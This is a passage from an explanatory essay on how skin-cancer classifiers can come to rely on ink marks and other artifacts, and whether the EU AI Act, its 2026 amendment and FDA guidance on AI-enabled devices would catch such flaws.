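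The argument above is only about accuracy on held-out images, which would look the same whether or not the classifier fails on certain images. It doesn't depend on whether anyone can name the cue. A dermatologist's record usually comes from a wider range of conditions, including patients with ink, rulers and plasters on their skin. She also knows what ink is, so she has a reason to ignore it that a network trained only on pictures and labels lacks.

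Still, we can't assume that dermatologists always ignore the ink. Researchers could show them the same moles with and without ink and count how often their answers change. If ink influenced them as much as it influenced the network, the objection would be a strong one against trusting doctors but not the classifier.

Even then, a classifier's errors would be more widespread than a dermatologist's. Two dermatologists have trained on different patients and probably have different bad habits, so one may catch the other's mistake. Every copy of a product has the same weights, so if one copy reacts to a scale bar, they all do, and a second opinion from another clinic with the same product is worth little.

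### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says one reason for the law is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Apart from outright bans, the strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside assessment before sale. A skin classifier like Moleanalyzer-Pro, which has a class IIa certificate under the medical-device rules, would normally count as high-risk, unlike a program that sorts holiday photographs.

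Article 10 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from, look for gaps, and check for and address biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against people who manipulate inputs to exploit a weakness.

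These duties are broad enough to cover a class-specific artifact. No cancer in the ISIC pictures has a coloured patch beside it, which is a gap in the data, and the resulting bias could endanger patients. But neither article prescribes a test that would find this gap, and a developer could check that the data are balanced by age, sex and skin colour without ever thinking of patches. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives examples of bias that concern people wrongly refused permits or public services. The robustness and cybersecurity duties are more promising, since a mark that anyone can draw on the skin is a weakness in the ordinary sense of the word.

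Much will depend on technical standards, because a system that conforms to the harmonised standards the EU has published is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the others were still in development. A standard that required tests with and without common marks would make a large difference.

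The 2026 amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule.) A classifier with an undiscovered artifact could therefore stay on the market unchanged. The exemption could also discourage manufacturers from fixing a classifier, if retraining the network to remove its reliance on ink counts as a significant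 change.

The rules for medical devices may become lighter still. The amendment lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety law already gives equal protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Separately, the European Commission (2025) has proposed changing the medical-device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. It is therefore uncertain how much of Articles 10 and 15 will apply directly to a skin classifier in 2028.

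### FDA guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews AI-enabled medical devices, published draft guidance in January 2025 that covers these devices from development to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA expects developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor the device after sale. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*). The FDA had put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, below its top priorities, and FDA guidance is not binding.

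A validation set could represent patients of every age group and skin type and still not include one picture of a harmless mole with ink beside it. If the set came from clinics that ink some moles, it would include a few such pictures, but the average could hide their effect, as in the clinic example above. Monitoring after sale is better suited to sudden changes. If false alarms jumped after a clinic bought a new camera with a scale bar, somebody might connect the two, but a mark that had been in the pictures from the start would cause no jump.

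A second document, the FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can describe future changes to a device in its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. It could use such a plan to retrain a skin classifier on pictures with ink added to both classes. This makes artifacts easier to correct once they are known, but doesn't help manufacturers find them.

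Both the European and the American approach allow an assessor to ask for more than an accuracy figure. The ink study needed 130 lesions, a surgical marker and a second photograph of each lesion. Before a product goes on sale, an assessor could ask for the same test with every mark common in the field, such as ink, rulers, patches and gel. The test would still miss any mark that nobody thought to include.
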